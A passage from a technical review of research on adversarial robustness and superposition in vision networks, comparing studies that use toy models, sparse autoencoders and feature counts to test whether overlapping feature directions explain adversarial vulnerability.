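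Robust units also matched slightly fewer concepts each, averaging 22.4 compared with 26.1 for non-robust units. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that robust units are more selective, but they counted a concept as matched at an overlap score of only 0.01. By that loose standard, both kinds of units respond to many concepts.

Like adversarial training, training on Stylized ImageNet can cause such a shift. A ResNet-50 trained on it had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than a standard one. Further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs reversed much of the change.

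In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people can tell what a unit responds to. They chose 84 units at random from each of nine networks, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more, so guessing would be right half the time. The example images were either real photographs or synthetic images made by gradient ascent. Thirty people judged each unit.

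With synthetic examples, participants did substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. They also did better on it than on every other network except GoogLeNet, for which researchers had originally tuned the visualisation method. With real photographs, participants were correct about 80% of the time for all the networks, and most differences between networks were not significant.

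This contrast suggests that adversarial training improves the synthetic images more than the units. If robust units responded to simpler or more consistent things, they should also have been easier to understand from real photographs. Even for the robust network, real photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images.

The task was easy because the two new photographs were the strongest and weakest activators in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs for the standard ResNet-50, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. They did not repeat this harder test on the robust network. Because the study included only one robust network, it also cannot show whether a larger attack budget makes units easier to understand.

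### Superposition and how interference adds up

Single units may be hard to understand because features do not line up with them. Suppose a layer has n units, and each feature has its own direction in the n-dimensional space of activations. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the layer's activations are

```
h  =  a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k·v_k
```

At most n directions can be perpendicular to one another. A layer can still store more than n features if the directions overlap slightly, and this is called superposition. It works as long as most features are absent from any one image. To read feature j, a later layer can take the dot product of h with vⱼ, assuming all directions have length 1:

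```
vⱼ·h  =  aⱼ  +  sum over the other features i of   aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ)
```

The last term is interference, which is small on ordinary images because few features are active and their overlaps partly cancel. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove much of what remains. But an attacker can activate many features at once and choose the sign of each change so that all the interference adds up in the same direction.

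For example, suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible, so that two feature directions have a typical overlap of 0.2. If an attacker changes only the target feature, by an amount ε, the target's reading changes by ε. A better attack of the same L2 length changes the target by 0.45ε and each of the other 99 features by about 0.09ε. Each of those 99 changes adds about 0.018ε to the target's reading, or 1.8ε together, which brings the total to 2.24ε. Superposition more than doubles the effect of the attack, and four-fifths of that effect comes from features unrelated to the target.

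The argument applies Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation to features instead of pixels. It is even closer to Allen-Zhu and Li's account of dense mixtures, though such mixtures can arise without a shortage of dimensions.

### Controlling superposition in a toy model

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. They tested this first on a small network that Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022. It compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to rebuild them:

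```
h  =  Wx                  (100 features to 20 hidden units)
x′ =  ReLU(Wᵀh + b)       (20 hidden units back to 100 features)
```

Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity. When the inputs are sparse, features rarely occur together, so the network can store more of them. Each stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so the sum of the squared entries of W, divided by the 20 hidden dimensions, gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition.

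Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these networks, with the chance of a feature being present ranging from 100% down to 10%. They attacked each with an L2 budget equal to a tenth of the average input's length. Sparser data led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. With an attack designed for these networks, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

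They then trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than standard ones and were harder to attack. In the pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one.

The robust networks often resisted attack better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number. A small example from later work by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues shows why. Three classes share two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1), so an attack that turns class 1 into class 2 pushes along (−1, 1). If class 3 lies along (1, 1), its overlap with that push is zero, and the attacker can't use evidence for class 3. If class 3 lies along (1, −1), the overlap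 is large, and the attacker can use that evidence. Both networks fit three features into two dimensions, but they are vulnerable to different perturbations.

### Sparse autoencoders on the Salman networks

In a real network, nobody knows the list of features in advance. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover it from the activations. It is a small network with a dictionary of many more directions than the layer has units, and it may use only a few of them for each input:

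```
z   =  the k largest entries of (W_enc·h + b), with all others set to zero
h′  =  W_dec·z
minimise   ‖h − h′‖₂²
```

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. The version above fixes the number of active entries in z at k. Another version lets that number vary and penalizes the total size of the entries.

Gorton and Lewis trained both versions on the outputs of each of the four stages of Salman ResNet-18s, which had been trained on full ImageNet at ε = 0, 1, 3 and 5. The dictionary had eight entries per unit. Because activation ranges differ between budgets, they first rescaled each network's activations using that network's activation mean and standard deviation. With k fixed at 8, 16 or 32, the reconstruction error fell as the training budget rose. They interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition.

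They also counted active features in clean and attacked images. These counts must come from the version with a penalty, since the other version always uses k features. The table gives averages over 100,000 images.

| Part of the network | Clean images | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
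| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In the last stage, the multi-step attack nearly tripled the number of active features, as expected if the attack works by activating many features that interfere with the target. But attacked images also produce activations unlike any in the autoencoder's training data. The autoencoder may need many dictionary entries to reconstruct them, even if the network has no matching features.

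The paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units. Those are the widths of ResNet-50, while the stages of ResNet-18, the network the paper names, have 64, 128, 256 and 512 units. The paper may list the wrong widths, or the experiments may have used a different network. The difference affects how to read the counts, because 351 active features is more than two-thirds of the width of a 512-unit layer but about a sixth of the width of a 2,048-unit layer. It does not affect the direction of the trend across budgets.

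### Less superposition or simpler activations

Gorton and Lewis write that they have no other hypothesis for why the reconstruction error falls. A simple example suggests one. Take two layers with 20 units each:

- Layer A stores 20 features in perpendicular directions, and all 20 are active on every image. It has no superposition. An autoencoder limited to eight active entries rebuilds it badly.
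- Layer B stores 100 features in overlapping directions, but only one is active on each image. It has a great deal of superposition. An autoencoder with 160 dictionary entries can rebuild it perfectly with a single active entry.

Reconstruction error at a fixed k therefore depends heavily on how many features are active at once and how unequal their strengths are. It can be lowest in the layer with the most superposition. Robust training could reduce the error just by making each image's activations simpler.

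Other measurements make this plausible. Kong and colleagues found that adversarial training made the variance of a layer's principal components fall off faster, at every layer of two networks. If the variance of the nth component falls as n^(−0.5), the first 32 of 512 components contain 23% of the total, compared with 35% if it falls as n^(−0.7). An autoencoder restricted to a few directions can reconstruct the activations more accurately in the second case, even if the number of features is the same. Rescaling all of a network's activations by a single mean and standard deviation does not remove this advantage. The loss of fine detail at large budgets would have a similar effect, because a network that ignores fur and feathers encodes less information about each photograph.

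The autoencoder results therefore show that representations become easier to summarise as ε grows from 0 to 5. Determining whether they also contain less superposition requires counting the features themselves.

### Robust networks with more features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose such a count. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, add up how strongly each dictionary entry is active over many images, and divide by the total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective number of features is

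```
F  =  exp( −p₁·log p₁ − p₂·log p₂ − … )
```

Four features with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, F is 2.6, so features that are rarely or weakly active count for less. Dividing F by the number of units gives a measure of superposition. In toy networks where the true value is known, the measure's correlation with it was 0.94.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features, F, by up to half in early layers, left it about the same in middle layers, and increased it up to fourfold in deep layers. If superposition caused vulnerability, F should have fallen in every layer. The increase in deep layers depended on width and vanished in a network with a quarter of the usual number of channels.

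Smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST followed a similar pattern. Adversarial training increased the number of features by up to a factor of two when there were two classes, and cut it by up to 60% when there were ten. Networks with a single hidden layer lost features when that layer had eight units and gained them when it had 512. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while networks with little spare capacity have to drop some.

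The effect could also reverse as the budget grew. With three classes, a budget of 0.1 increased the number of features, but 0.3 reduced it below the standard network's. Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for this. They list budgets of 0.1 to 0.3 for all their experiments. These are ordinary L∞ values for MNIST, but the CIFAR-10 budgets were probably closer to 8/255. In the widest ResNet-18, the count rose by nearly 80 times its starting value per unit of ε, which would be about a 25-fold increase at a budget of 0.3.

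The dictionary had four entries per channel, so F could not exceed four times the number of channels. F could therefore rise fourfold in the deep layer only if the layer started with no more effective features than channels. By this measure, the standard network had little or no superposition in that layer, and adversarial training moved it closer to superposition.

Some of the rise may come from the measuring method. Bereska and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty for every network. If adversarial training makes a layer's activations larger, the same penalty constrains the autoencoder less, so it can use more entries. Gorton and Lewis avoided most of this problem by rescaling. The count also assumes that each dictionary entry is one real feature, but an autoencoder can split one feature into several or merge several into one.

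The two studies contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest. Gorton and Lewis measured how well a few features describe one image, while Bereska and colleagues measured how many features a layer uses over a whole dataset. A layer can improve on the first measure and rise on the second, as layer B does compared with layer A. The tasks also differ, and a ResNet-18 has ample capacity for ten classes but not for 1,000. Bereska and colleagues' own rule would therefore predict a loss of features in the Salman ResNet-18s and a smaller loss in the WideResNets, whose clean accuracy falls less as the budget grows. Counting F in both families at every budget would test this.

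### A toy model with features of two strengths

If robust networks do store fewer features, they might be dropping the non-robust ones. Elimadi tested this in August 2026 with the same toy network. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 features that Elimadi had labelled non-robust. At two of the four sparsity levels, standard training on the same data dropped none.

The numbers in the setup largely guarantee this result. Each input value is a random number between 0 and 1, which the program sets to zero if it is below the sparsity S. It then multiplies the 30 robust features by 6 and the 70 non-robust ones by 0.2. The attack budget is a tenth of the average input's length. At S = 0.8, this gives:

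| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Strength of an active robust feature | 4.8 to 6 |
| Strength of an active non-robust feature | 0.16 to 0.2 |
| Average length of an input | about 13 |
| Attack budget | about 1.3 |
| Length needed to erase all active non-robust features at once | about 0.7 |

The attack can erase every weak feature in an input with about half of its budget, but it cannot remove even one strong feature. No feature has a strength close to the budget. Leaving out a weak feature adds at most 0.04 to the training loss, compared with 36 for a strong one, so dropping all 70 weak features barely increases the loss.

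The experiment confirms that an L2 budget can make a network drop features that standard training would keep, but it doesn't show where the cut-off is. If the feature strengths ranged continuously from 0.2 to 6, the same experiment could test whether the network drops each feature when the budget reaches that feature's strength, as a natural extension of Li and Li's theory would predict.

In another of Elimadi's experiments, all 100 features have the same strength, so the setup does less to determine the result. The budget at S = 0.8 is about 0.4, roughly half the strength of an active feature. Adversarially trained networks still dropped more features than standard ones, and the dropped features tended to interfere more with the rest. This supports a link between robustness and interference that does not depend on weak features. However, Elimadi limited the experiment to sparsities from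 0.78 to 0.90, the range in which the effect appeared consistently. At 0.98 and above, both kinds of network kept every feature.

### Vulnerability without superposition

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in 2025 under a slightly different title, studied the overlap between class directions. These are the rows of weights in the final classifier, so no autoencoder is needed to find them. Suppose a linear layer W compresses the input and the classifier has direction wₛ for the correct class and wₜ for another class. The L2 perturbation that most increases the second score relative to the first is proportional to

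```
δ  ∝  Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)
```

The attack therefore changes each input in proportion to its overlap with the difference between the two classes, even if that input is evidence for neither class.

In small networks trained to find which class has the most evidence, perturbations from projected gradient descent closely matched this formula (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. These results show that superposition alone is enough to make a network vulnerable.

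The way networks arrange their features may also explain why attacks transfer between them. Separately trained networks arranged their features differently when the inputs were unrelated to one another, and 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when strong correlations between inputs forced the same arrangement on every network.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the classifier. The narrower the layer, the more the ten class directions overlapped, and the better these overlaps predicted which other class scores an attack would change. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The table also lists the transformers' accuracy under attacks with an L∞ budget of 2/255.

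| Dimensions before the classifier | Average overlap of class directions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

Overlap falls by a factor of five from the first row to the last, but accuracy under attack barely changes, and the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack falls slightly. Superposition shapes the attacks on these networks but doesn't determine how often they succeed. Features in earlier layers might still overlap, but Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

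The Salman networks also suggest that a shortage of dimensions does not fully explain adversarial vulnerability. ResNet-18 has to fit 1,000 class directions into 512 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions, enough for all 1,000 to be perpendicular, yet an attack with a test budget of 0.5 reduces a standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 3%. The WideResNets also have 2,048 dimensions, so crowding among class directions cannot explain why they lose less clean accuracy than ResNet-50 as the training budget grows.

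Stevinson and colleagues also checked whether sparse autoencoders remain usable on attacked images. In a standard vision transformer trained on images and captions, they replaced one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. On images the network had classified correctly, accuracy stayed at 99% for three of the four layers tested and fell to 86% for the last. On successfully attacked images, accuracy rose from zero to only 1% or 2% in the same three layers, and to 11% in the last. The reconstructions therefore preserve most of what makes an attack work, but they are least reliable in the last layer. This matters for the feature counts of Gorton and Lewis, who found the jump from 126 to 351 active features in the last stage of their network.
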